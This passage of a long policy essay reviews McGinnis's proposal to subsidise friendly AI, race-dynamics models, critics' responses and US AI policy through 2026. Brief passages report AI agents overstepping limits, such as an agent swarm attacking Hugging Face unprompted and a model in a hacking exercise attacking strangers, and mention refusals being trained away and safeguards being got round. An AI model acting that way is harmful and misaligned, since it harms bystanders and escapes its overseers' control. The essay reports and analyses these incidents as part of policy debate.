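| Subsidy, *k* = 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 36% | 1.8 years |
| Subsidy, *k* = 4 | 2 | 7 | 22% | 1.1 years |
| Rule that only careful projects obey | 0.5 | 3 | 14% | 2.9 years |
| Rule that slows only careless projects | 1 | 2 | 33% | 3.3 years |
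| Rule that halves both rates | 0.5 | 1.5 | 25% | 5 years |
| Subsidy (*k* = 0.5) and rule on careless projects | 2 | 2.5 | 44% | 2.2 years |

McGinnis expected only careful projects to obey the rules, because law-abiding American researchers would slow down and rogue states would not. A rule that slows careless projects does nearly as well as the subsidy, and it delays AI instead of hastening it. A rule that slows everyone equally also gains time, though it does not change the odds that a careful project finishes first.

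The proposal assumes that careful projects remain careful once they have the money. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modeled firms that choose how to divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brought AGI sooner. Whether it made AGI more or less dangerous depended on whether the market had passed a critical size, beyond which firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. In the model, dividing the same total among more firms raises the risk, because more of it goes into speed. A program on the NIH model, which would spread its money over many teams, could therefore raise the risk if those teams compete to build AGI. The paper also gives some support to what it calls cautious public entry, which could improve matters in some markets and is close to what McGinnis wanted.

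Capability spillover also matters in another recent model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how to divide computing power between safety and capability, with safety knowledge accumulating and making AI less hazardous. In the cases it tests, committing to a fixed rule for the division has little downside as long as safety work does not also advance capability. McGinnis's grants would not meet that condition, because they required work that advanced both.

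### Rewards and sanctions compared

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, compared ways of encouraging developers to be careful. Their model has 100 developers, who race in pairs and tend to copy those who do better. A safe developer takes about 100 rounds to finish a race. Each round, the market pays 4 units, which the two developers share in proportion to their speed. A safe developer spends 1 unit a round on precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one spends nothing on them and, in the main comparison, moves at speed 1.5. The first to finish wins 10,000 units, and a tie splits the prize. An unsafe winner may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

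The prize is large enough to determine the outcome almost entirely. When two safe developers tie, the prize is worth 50 units a round to each. Two unsafe developers finish sooner, so it is worth 75 a round to each if there is no disaster. Once the risk of disaster passes one third, the expected value falls below 50, and both would do better by being safe. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 150 a round, so safe behavior prevails only when the risk exceeds about 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, developers would be better off if all of them were safe, yet unsafe behavior prevails.

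Han and colleagues then let safe developers punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities, or reward a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either choice also slowed the developer that made it.

When the risk was between 33 and 78 percent, punishment usually reduced unsafe behavior at least as much as reward did. It could work even when it slowed the punisher as much as the target. Reward did better only when it slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient considerably more. For example, if the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3, developers who give rewards have an advantage over unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 44 percent, rather than 78. These developers help safe behavior spread but remain rare, because safe developers who accept rewards and never give any do even better.

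When the risk was below one third, fast development was preferable in the model, but strong punishment still suppressed it. Han and colleagues called this over-regulation and found that rewards did not cause it. They concluded that rewards are safer when a technology's risk is unknown, and that sanctions may work better once people know the risk is high.

This gives McGinnis some support, since nobody in 2010 knew how risky strong AI would be. His proposal also avoids a weakness of rewards in the model, where competitors have to pay for them. Tax-funded grants slow down no developer and do not depend on developers' generosity. However, a disaster in the model hurts only the developer who caused it, which is why a 30 percent chance of one can count as acceptable. If disasters also harmed bystanders, unsafe development would be worth the risk in far fewer cases, and over-regulation would be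 less of a concern, or hardly one at all with human survival at stake. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that models of this kind mostly assume that the winner takes everything and leave out the social setting, including arrangements such as shared safety tests that might weaken the race.

People do not always play such games as theorists expect. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people playing a similar race in pairs. Unsafe moves were faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but they increased the winner's risk of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted safer play at a maximum of 90 percent than at 60, but found no significant difference. The opponent mattered more than the maximum risk. People were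 more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. They also tended to take more risks when behind and fewer when ahead, although that effect was statistically fragile. All these patterns came from unplanned analyses.

If companies behave the same way, a subsidy that puts a careful project ahead could push its rivals into taking more risks, an effect the toy race leaves out. But the rivals might also copy the project's caution, since people in the experiment responded to safe moves with safe moves. The experiment did not include rewards or sanctions, so it does not test Han and colleagues' comparison.

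Experiments with language models have not settled the matter either. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same kind of race with two to five players. The models followed no common strategy, and even those with similar rates of unsafe moves responded differently to risk and to their opponents. A model could remember the rules well and still lose track of the state of the game, so its moves are poor evidence of how a company would behave.

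### A head start over a garage

The proposal's worst problem comes from McGinnis's own argument against bans, which held that people can do AI research in a garage. If a garage is enough to build strong AI, no grant program can secure a head start for careful projects, because its managers would not know how many competitors there were, and those competitors could succeed with hardly any money. If strong AI instead takes enormous computing power, a well-funded project can stay ahead, but its rivals would also need large facilities that inspectors can find, which makes a ban less hopeless than he claimed.

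He could reply that people can do useful research in a garage but that those with the most computing power will get furthest first. This fits his phrase about a head start in calculating power, and it resembles what has happened, since a few large companies lead and others follow some months behind. But a lead that short gives friendly AI very little time. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) argues that countries should not give up safety rules for technological leads that disappear within months. A careful project's lead may be just as short, and it helps only if people can build and install defenses before it ends. The project also needs time for its own precautions, and Yudkowsky observed that the shorter its lead, the less it can slow its AI's self-improvement for the sake of safety.

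Nor could a modest program match the leading companies' spending today, though McGinnis could reasonably have expected otherwise in 2010.

Grants could still help without creating a head start. If researchers publish safeguards that are cheap and easy to adopt, some careless projects may become careful ones. In the toy race, moving one unit from the careless rate to the careful rate makes both equal to 2. The careful projects' chance of winning doubles to 50 percent, better than under any policy in the table, and AI arrives no sooner. McGinnis hoped that public support would lead developers to take safety seriously, and that hope fits this version of the program better than his talk of a head start does. Some spillover would also be desirable, because the public would want every developer to copy the safeguards. But developers may refuse safeguards that slow them down, and a legal requirement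 would give them a reason to change their minds that a grant to somebody else does not.

### Combining subsidy with regulation

Medical research funded by the NIH, the agency McGinnis took as his model, is also regulated, although he presented support and regulation as alternatives for AI. The Food and Drug Administration decides which of the resulting drugs companies may sell, and the NIH attaches conditions to its own funding. Since the late 1970s, any institution that accepts NIH support for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, has had to follow the agency's safety guidelines in all such research, including work that others pay for.

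A friendly AI program could likewise require anyone who took a grant to apply safeguards to all their AI projects. This condition would avoid most of McGinnis's objections to mandates, because developers who disliked it could decline the money. For the same reason, it would not bind companies that don't need grants, which now include all the leading ones.

Later work has mostly treated subsidies and regulation as compatible. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) suggests using incentives to complement monitoring and direct regulation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that audits and fines can increase spending on safety without extra public funds, but that they reduce the profits from adopting AI, which might slow its spread. Grants cost taxpayers money but do not have that drawback, and a government could use the fines to help pay for them.

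Restraint can also make safety research more productive. *Against racing to AGI* borrows a model from Joe Carlsmith in which AI is safe as long as its capability stays below the level its developers can handle. Safety research raises that level, and restraint keeps capability from overtaking it. Restraint also gives researchers more time to work with each generation of AI, so the same grant would achieve more if a rule slowed the leading developers.

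McGinnis's best reason for not combining grants with regulation is that a rule may slow the careful projects the grants are meant to help. That would be a serious problem if, as he believed, careless developers would ignore the rule. It is a much smaller problem if the rule binds the few companies at the frontier, some of which are careless.

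## First responses, 2010 to 2015

McGinnis kept working on the essay's themes for several years, but the grants for friendly AI became a small part of a larger project on how governments learn. *Laws for Learning in an Age of Acceleration* (McGinnis 2011) addressed constitutional lawyers. It came out of *Constitutional Transformations* (2011), a William & Mary Law Review symposium on the changing role of government, whose other contributors wrote about presidential power, federalism and government data mining. Princeton University Press published his book *Accelerating Democracy: Transforming Governance through Technology* in December 2012, with a 2013 date.

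### What the book added

Chapter six of *Accelerating Democracy* shares the essay's title, "Accelerating AI." The surrounding chapters cover policy experiments, the news media, political bias and prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the price serves as an estimate of each event's probability. In 2010 McGinnis gave AI's usefulness to government as his second reason for funding it. In the book that usefulness is the main subject, and AI is one of several tools for finding out what a policy will do.

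He also changed some of the wording. The essay proposed a program that would start modestly and grow if it worked, whereas the book called for "substantial government support for Friendly AI." The two are compatible if "substantial" describes the program's eventual size. But no government had tried the modest version in the meantime, so he had no results to justify the stronger word.

His new definition of friendly AI was "the category of AI that will not ultimately prove dangerous to humans." The essay had asked only that a machine not decide on its own to harm people, so an obedient machine controlled by a murderous government would have qualified. The book's definition excludes such a machine. But the word "ultimately" makes the definition hard to apply, because a grant panel must decide which projects to fund before the outcome is known.

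The definition of strong AI also changed. In the essay, rapid self-improvement would probably follow once machines reached the human level, but the book makes it part of the definition. The new definition therefore assumes an answer to a question that the AAAI panel had considered open.

### Prizes, subsidies and rules

McGinnis also made the general case for subsidy to the White House Office of Management and Budget, which reports to Congress each year on the costs and benefits of federal regulations and invites comments on its draft. In *Comments on Draft 2013 Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs*, he urged the office to consider subsidies and prizes as a routine part of reviewing any regulation.

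His argument was partly political. A rule on carbon emissions imposes large costs on a few energy companies, which organize to defeat it, while each member of the public gains only a little. A prize funded by general taxation costs each taxpayer very little, and many companies will support it because they hope to win. Subsidies are therefore easier to enact than rules. This is probably true of AI as well, partly because a grant to one developer doesn't require anything of the others. Careless developers would have no reason to oppose such a grant, but it may also do little to change what they do.

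The comments seem to weaken his case for funding friendly AI through grants. In them, he wrote that prizes may be better than direct subsidies when the government cannot easily observe the quality of research. Friendly AI was too vague a goal for a prize, as he had said in 2010, but officials could not easily judge the research either, which was a reason to avoid grants. Peer review helps with this if a field has enough experts who agree on what good work looks like, but in 2013 friendly AI had very few.

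He was also friendlier to regulation than he had been in the essay. He now wrote that new technology could solve a social problem "either as a substitute for regulation or in conjunction with regulation." If limits on emissions at home led companies to invent a cheap way of cutting them, he explained, countries that had refused to join any agreement might adopt it anyway. The same could happen with AI. A safety rule that bound only American developers might lead them to invent cheap safeguards, which foreign developers could then copy. That would be a reason to regulate without a treaty, and the essay had not considered it.

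McGinnis also accepted that agencies might have to take "quite radical action" against relatively small probabilities of catastrophe, even if it burdened members of the public. He wanted experiments and prediction markets to provide better evidence for such action. Joy could have agreed with that principle, but the two would still have disagreed about how dangerous AI was.

In another article, for the Ripon Forum, a Republican policy magazine, McGinnis praised President Obama's proposal to map the human brain "because it will speed the development of artificial intelligence." He welcomed faster AI because he expected it to improve forecasts and policy, and he did not make safeguards the reason for the spending. Brain maps have contributed little to later language models, so brain mapping did not speed up AI in the way he expected.

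### Zachary David's critique

The most detailed response to the proposal came from outside law. Zachary David, who worked in algorithmic trading and was studying mathematics and data science, published *Technologies of Future Governments and Electorates* on his own website in July 2013. He liked the book and recommended it as a primer, but considered the chapter on AI its biggest weakness.

David first complained that McGinnis had learned about AI from a single circle. The book often cited the economists Robin Hanson and Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, who spoke at the Singularity Institute's conferences. It also relied on Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, whom David called cofounders of the Institute, and its only contemporary work in AI came from Yudkowsky. David even included the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog where McGinnis had promoted the book with guest posts, in this circle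 because he believed George Mason professors ran it.

Some of these links are wrong. Eugene Volokh, who founded the blog, taught at UCLA, although several contributors were at George Mason. Kurzweil and Thiel helped found the Institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, not the Institute itself. Members of the circle also disagreed about McGinnis's question. As Sotala and Yampolskiy recount, Kurzweil doubted that anyone could yet devise a strategy to guarantee safe AI, and thought the best hope was to foster good values in society, which machines might then absorb. Hanson expected AI to transform the economy but doubted that this would be a major danger. He cared less about machines' goals than about whether they would obey the law and respect people's property.

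The complaint is fairer when limited to safety. In 2010, McGinnis had cited only Yudkowsky's design document for the claim that programmers could make AI friendly, and David found no sign of wider reading in the book. A government deciding where to spend research money would want to hear from more than one school of thought.

David also expected friendly AI research to be useless to governments for decades. McGinnis had argued that progress in AI would help officials analyze data long before strong AI arrived. David replied that this would be true only if the researchers produced working tools along the way, and the Institute's researchers were mostly doing mathematical logic. They studied, for example, the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change would be an improvement. Such work might one day show how a machine could improve itself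 without losing its goals, but it would not help officials with tasks such as forecasting unemployment.

He was right about the Institute's work, which did not lead to the systems developers later built. By 2024 the Institute, renamed MIRI, had turned mainly to policy and public warnings because it thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time. But his objection mostly doesn't apply to McGinnis's proposal, because McGinnis would have required every funded project to advance AI, which would have excluded pure logic.

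Safety research also had commercial uses once it moved into machine learning. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, showed how to train a system on people's choices between pairs of its behaviors. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a model that only continued text into one that follows instructions, which led to ChatGPT. McGinnis could cite this as proof that making AI do what people want also makes it more useful. It is equally an example of safety research advancing AI capabilities, since the method helped start the commercial race.

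### Bad users and faulty machines

David doubted that friendly AI would remove the danger even if the research succeeded. He quoted Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who advised the Institute but disagreed with it on this subject. Goertzel worried less about machines that escaped control than about "nasty people" who would use early, obedient machines for bad ends. David concluded that if the threat came from humans, friendly AI could do nothing about it.

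McGinnis's new definition covers this case, since a machine that bad people can easily use against others does "prove dangerous to humans." But nothing in his grant program was designed to prevent it. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests helps, but fails when someone steals or downloads the model and trains the refusals away. The attacks on Firefox built with an open-weight model suggest that Goertzel's worry was sound. The worry about control also remains, since nobody told the model in the British hacking exercise of July 2026 to attack strangers. A public program would need to deal with both misuse and loss of control.

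David also relied on a second expert, Hugo de Garis, who had called friendly AI a "dangerous delusion." De Garis argued that even if someone proved that an AI's code would keep it friendly through every revision, cosmic rays could alter its circuits and so change its goals. This is a weak account of how machines might turn hostile. Engineers already protect memory chips with codes that detect and correct such errors, and a random fault is far more likely to make a program malfunction than to give it a coherent new purpose. An AI acting to preserve its goals would also have good reason to check itself for faults. The objection is sound in one respect, because a proof about a program holds only under its assumptions about the machine and the world, and those can be false. De Garis was also an odd ally for someone worried about human survival, since Sotala and Yampolskiy list him among those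 who thought it might not matter if machines replaced humanity.

### Whether machine learning deserved the grants

Instead, David proposed funding machine learning, in which computers use data to find good solutions to clearly defined problems. It had already produced speech recognition and spam filters, and he thought it was far less likely to wipe out humanity.

He gave an example from politics. A website called iSideWith, launched for the 2012 election, matched people with the presidential candidate closest to their views, weighted by how much each issue mattered to them. David wanted to extend this to the whole ballot. A program could learn from voting records how candidates behave in office, and which mixtures of Democrats and Republicans pass which kinds of law. It would then recommend the votes most likely to bring about what the voter wanted, which might differ from picking the candidate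 they liked best for each office. People have little reason to study politics when one vote almost never decides an election, and an app that studied it for them would largely remove that problem.

The matching is easy, but the forecasting is much harder than he allowed. A spam filter learns from millions of messages, while the country elects a new Congress only once every two years, so there are few past cases for predicting what a given mix of members will do. The app also runs into a problem David raised at the start of his essay, where he warned against using models to decide which goals to pursue, because whoever writes the app's questions decides which issues count.

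David's preference for machine learning was an excellent forecast of where useful AI would come from, but he was wrong to think it a safe alternative to strong AI. He described machine learning as suited to problems with a limited set of inputs and a way of scoring the answers. Predicting the next word of a text fits that description, since the vocabulary is finite and a program can score every guess. Training on that one narrow problem at enormous scale gave models abilities in mathematics, programming and conversation that nobody had specified. The Toronto group had won the image-recognition contest less than a year before David wrote, but his stated favorites were random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees, and genetic algorithms, which breed solutions by mutation and selection. McGinnis had singled out this kind of breeding as a way to get dangerous AI.

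David wanted the government to pay for better data analysis "without increasing existential risk." If it had taken his advice in 2013, it would have sped up the technology behind today's most capable systems without attaching any safety conditions. McGinnis's program was vague but did require safeguards. But a panel that knew AI only through the Singularity Institute might have funded the wrong kind of safety research for years. The better program would have paid for research on how to make machine learning safe, combining David's field with McGinnis's condition.

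McGinnis and David may have disagreed less than David's tone suggests. David wrote in a footnote that McGinnis would probably agree with funding many kinds of researcher, and that McGinnis might have been using "friendly AI" incorrectly, without realizing how specific its implications were. The 2010 essay shows that McGinnis did realize. In a note, he gave the Institute's goal as ending "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity," then proposed a weaker definition of his own. But someone who read only the book, and knew what Yudkowsky meant by "friendly AI," could easily suppose that McGinnis wanted the government to finance the Institute's research.

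Sotala and Yampolskiy avoided the confusion by using "friendly AI" only for Yudkowsky's proposal and "safe AGI" for the general aim. They summarized McGinnis as wanting funding for "safe AGI", which is what he meant by "friendly AI".

### A review from the small-government side

*Achieving Democracy with Technological Change*, a Law & Liberty review of McGinnis's book, came from a classical liberal, someone who wants a small state and broad individual freedom. The reviewer agreed with most of the book's recommendations but thought McGinnis too ready to accept that government is big and will stay big. McGinnis had explained the modern administrative state as a response to technological change. The reviewer answered that much of it, such as social insurance, wage rules and arts funding, reflects a change in political philosophy and has little to do with technology.

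The reviewer's complaint about subsidies concerned prediction markets, internet access and, apparently, political campaigns. The reviewer did not mention grants for friendly AI, and summarized the AI chapter as advice that government should not stand in the way. The magazine's page for an interview with McGinnis, Law & Liberty's *Accelerating Democracy*, describes his position in the same terms. That reading is close to the hands-off approach that McGinnis had attributed to the Singularity Institute and rejected. Readers who disliked regulation seem to have noticed his case against it, which they already agreed with, and overlooked his case for subsidies.

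McGinnis hoped that better information would help with goals nearly everyone shares, such as good schools and a clean environment. The reviewer pointed out that low taxes are also a widely shared goal, and that politics begins where such goals conflict. Voters with a perfect forecast of what a school program would cost and achieve would still have to decide whether to pay for it. McGinnis had conceded in 2010 that AI would not end ideological battles over the interpretation of data, and claimed only that more facts would discourage extreme and unsupported positions. The objection does not refute that modest claim, but it shows that the benefit he expected from AI in government depends on voters and politicians wanting the facts, and a grant for AI research cannot make them want those facts.

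### The survey's verdict

Sotala and Yampolskiy gave the essay its most careful scholarly treatment in a survey they circulated as a technical report in 2013, before the journal version appeared. They sorted proposals for dealing with dangerous AI into things society could do, external constraints on machines, and safer designs. They put McGinnis's proposal in the first group, under regulating research. After describing review boards and a possible treaty, they present "in contrast" his view that government should not regulate AI but should pay for research into making it safe.

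They discussed two similar ideas alongside it. Legg suggested funding teams as a venture capitalist would. Goertzel wanted researchers to develop safe AI in the open, with code anyone could read, and preferred this to regulation. Hibbard also favored open-source development but wanted regulation as well. Open development serves a different purpose from McGinnis's grants. It lets outsiders find mistakes and copy good safeguards, but it also gives careless projects everything the careful ones have built, so it cannot produce the head start that McGinnis was counting on.

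In the discussion of regulation, Sotala and Yampolskiy cited McGinnis once for his grants and three times for the obstacles to restricting AI, such as the incentive one country's restraint might give others. They added obstacles he had not considered. Developers who regard the rules as a nuisance may obey only their letter, so a regulator has to persuade the whole field as well as governments. Industries that stand to gain or lose from AI will lobby over the rules. They also cited the economist James Miller's warning that a country losing the race might start a nuclear war to stop its rival from finishing.

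"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk," a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, presented the difficulties of regulation as worse than McGinnis had, but was still "generally supportive of regulation." It argued that countries had successfully brought many other technologies under international regulation, and that an arms race in AI seemed one of the worst possible outcomes, worth trying to avoid even if the chances of success were poor. The survey listed regulation among the most promising approaches for the medium term, but admitted not knowing which form would work best.

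A small chance of preventing a disaster justifies a great deal of effort only if a failed attempt does little harm. McGinnis and Yudkowsky both thought that trying to restrict AI would itself give the lead to worse people. That risk depends on the kind of rule. A country that stops its research alone may well lose its lead, but one that keeps working while it negotiates a treaty gives up much less. McGinnis's objection is therefore strongest against unilateral bans, whereas Sotala and Yampolskiy were mainly thinking of international agreements.

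They did not reject McGinnis's proposed grants, and they argued for starting safety research early. One of their comparisons was with asteroids. On a fairly high estimate, an impact that threatens civilization happens once in a hundred thousand years, which is about a 0.1 percent chance per century. They thought human-level AI within a century was considerably more likely than that, and people generally consider even the asteroid risk worth studying. This is a better argument for a small public program than anything in McGinnis's essay, because it holds as long as the research is worth more than it costs, whether or not the funded projects win a race.

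### How far the argument reached

Other responses from these years were minor. Wikipedia's editors added a short paragraph on the proposal to the entry *Friendly artificial intelligence*, quoting the sentence about peer review panels. They placed it next to a suggestion by James Barrat, who wrote a popular book on the dangers of AI, for a partnership between governments and companies modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Because the entry is about Yudkowsky's concept, it could lead readers to the same misunderstanding as David's critique. The philosopher Pablo Stafforini also lists McGinnis's essay in his online bibliography.

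More people read the book than the essay, but for other reasons. Alonso (2013), in *Book review* for the London School of Economics, praised McGinnis's ingenuity in helping citizens judge the consequences of their political choices, which is the subject of most of the book.

The argument drew few responses, even though it had been published in a leading law review and again by a university press. It came at a bad time. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, mainstream academics did not yet regard human-level AI as a serious threat, so officials had little reason to fund protection against it. Governments later funded AI safety research, but that is not evidence that they got the idea from McGinnis. Yudkowsky had recommended selective support in 2001 and Bostrom had described differential progress soon afterwards, and both had far more readers among the people who went on to work on AI safety.

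## The argument about falling behind rivals, 2017 to 2026

On July 15, 2017, Elon Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI was the "biggest risk we face as a civilization" and asked them to regulate it. McGinnis answered within days in a column for Law & Liberty, *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. He called Musk a visionary entrepreneur but a bad social planner, and wrote that federal and state governments should speed up AI development and not regulate it.

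He had reached the same conclusion in 2010, and he still thought that a country that restrained its own researchers would only help its enemies. In 2010, though, he had been worried about rogue states such as North Korea, which might build something dangerous but could hardly overtake the United States. By 2017 he was worried about China, which he thought could overtake it. His "great fear" was that America would fall behind even without regulation, because China has more people to generate data and its universities put more weight on the sciences. Five days after Musk spoke, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

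McGinnis also had better evidence of progress. IBM's Watson had beaten the best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and Google's AlphaGo had just beaten the world's best player of the board game Go. Good Go players often can't explain their moves, so nobody could have written their strategies into a program. AlphaGo instead learned from records of human play and from games against itself, which made it a much better sign of what was coming than Deep Blue had been. McGinnis wrote that AlphaGo had studied 30 million games, but the figure refers to positions.

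He drew a doubtful lesson from it. He reasoned that if data trains AI, the most populous country has an advantage. Three months later DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which beat the earlier versions after learning only from games against itself. Language models need enormous amounts of human writing, but developers in any country can collect most of it from the internet. Chips and money turned out to be scarcer than data, and the United States had more of both.

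McGinnis's leading proposal in the column was to give green cards, after security vetting, to anyone with a doctorate from a genuine university and to any foreigner accepted by an American doctoral program in computer science. He gave one sentence to grants for friendly AI, the center of his 2010 proposal. The new emphasis makes sense if the main danger is losing to China, because skilled immigrants speed up American AI development whether or not they work on safety.

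He also gave a new reason for wanting America to lead. He thought malevolent AI was more likely to come from less free societies, because researchers there face less criticism. American researchers can criticize each other's work, but the rivalry can weaken the norms he was counting on. Google promised in 2018 not to use AI for weapons. As Abiri recounts, it quietly dropped the promise in 2025 while arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

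McGinnis had therefore kept his view for seven years, though he now paid less attention to safety. He does not seem to have been prominent in the debate since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so it is unclear whether he would still defend the view in the same form. Far more powerful people have since made the same argument.

### American policy from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies training very large models to notify the government and share their safety test results, but not to get permission. Biden also told agencies to speed up visas for AI researchers, which was closer to McGinnis's 2017 proposal than anything in the orders that followed.

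President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (quoted in Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*). His AI Action Plan of July 2025 justified this aim on the grounds that the country with the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military ..." (quoted in American Global Strategies, 2026). On immigration, Trump moved in the opposite direction, imposing a $100,000 fee in September 2025 on new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire engineers from abroad.

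Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. The ban would have nullified existing state laws as well as preventing new ones, and American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (2025) describes how it divided the party's technology enthusiasts from its social conservatives. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to one. On November 20 Republicans tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025), and failed again.

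Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. *China races ahead on AI* (Maginnis, 2025; a different writer from McGinnis) defended the order by comparing it with the 1990s, when Washington left the early internet largely alone and American companies came to dominate it. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and the states went on legislating, although McGinnis had told them not to in 2017. His book, however, had recommended learning from policy experiments, and differing state AI laws would be one.

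In 2026 the administration began to combine the race with some oversight. The Commerce Department signed voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*, and it already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump then signed an order on advanced AI that told agencies to develop voluntary frameworks and reporting standards, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*. Graylin and Rosenwasser write in Lawfare that on June 12 the Commerce Department also directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, because someone might have found a way around their cybersecurity safeguards.

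The companies themselves then asked for a slower pace. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also supported a coordinated slowdown, as did Musk, the head of SpaceX, who had called for restraint in his speech to the governors nine years earlier. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected an emergency moratorium, saying that China would overtake the United States (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). Phillips (2026), in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*,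 called this the main argument against regulation.

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on superintelligence. It consists of internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, all of them voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*), although the White House had just taken steps toward a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

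Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, which would still need Trump's signature. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hopes the threat of a veto will lead to light regulation. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, thinks that unless Congress acts, the states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens.

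Nothing suggests that McGinnis influenced any of this. Executive orders cite statutes and earlier orders, not law review articles. Politicians who see a race with China can easily work out that rules might slow their side down, and they seem to have reached the argument independently. They use only half of McGinnis's argument, which in 2010 paired the case against restraint with a program to make AI safe.

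### The case for restraint

The argument is strongest when its supporters admit how small the American lead is. In June 2026 David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar," put it at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Sacks is an advocate, but Epoch AI's average of seven months falls within his range. If an agency took six months to approve each new model and Chinese developers did not wait, most of the lead would be gone after the first approval. That loss might be permanent, which would make it harder to correct than a missing rule, which a government can add later.

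Other arguments for regulatory restraint do not depend on a foreign rival. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that the law must not chase technology, however fast it moves, in part because regulated companies tend to capture their regulators. Swanson (2026), in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, fears a partnership between government and the largest AI companies "under the guise of safety," and thinks competition often regulates best. Capture is a danger when only five laboratories are at the frontier and their staff know more than any official. But competition is a poor substitute for regulation, because it punishes companies for disappointing their customers and does little to protect anyone else.

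Amodei's position is harder for either side to dismiss, because he accepts McGinnis's premise and still wants strict rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Yet he proposes a federal law that, as Parekh describes it, would let an agency block a company from training a model at all. Parekh calls this close to a license to train, the form of regulation against which McGinnis's argument was strongest. Rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI is a fair description of McGinnis's head start, but Amodei says his "race to the top" does not mean that. He wants responsible companies to set an example that others feel pressure to copy. However, Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies concerned, and rules it already follows might burden its competitors more.

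In his September essay, Amodei argues that slowing down for an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and that America could do so without losing its lead. But that lead is only seven months, so a one-year delay would erase it unless Chinese developers slowed down too. Amodei's plan therefore includes global coordination and continued chip export controls. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes one form of coordination, a bargain between the American and Chinese governments over the pace of development.

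### Abiri's three assumptions

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, published the fullest reply to the argument in 2025. He calls its conclusion the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that governments should put off safety rules because every month of extra speed does more for national security than the rules would. They expect to "win first, tidy up later." Abiri does not dispute that national security matters or that countries are competing. He asks whether deregulation delivers the security it promises, and finds that it would have to satisfy three assumptions at once:

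1. A burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow developers down enough to affect the race.
3. Being first adds more to a country's security than hasty, lightly governed AI takes away.

He cites McGinnis's 2010 essay in a footnote as a case for supporting friendly AI under light-touch governance. His criticism applies only partly to McGinnis, who never proposed leaving safety until after victory. But McGinnis's argument did depend on the first two assumptions, because without them a domestic rule would put the United States at little disadvantage.

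### How long a lead lasts

Abiri's main evidence against a lasting lead comes from Stanford's AI Index. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.26 percent in January 2024 to 1.70 percent in February 2025. On a test of mathematical reasoning, it fell from 24.3 to 1.6 points. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

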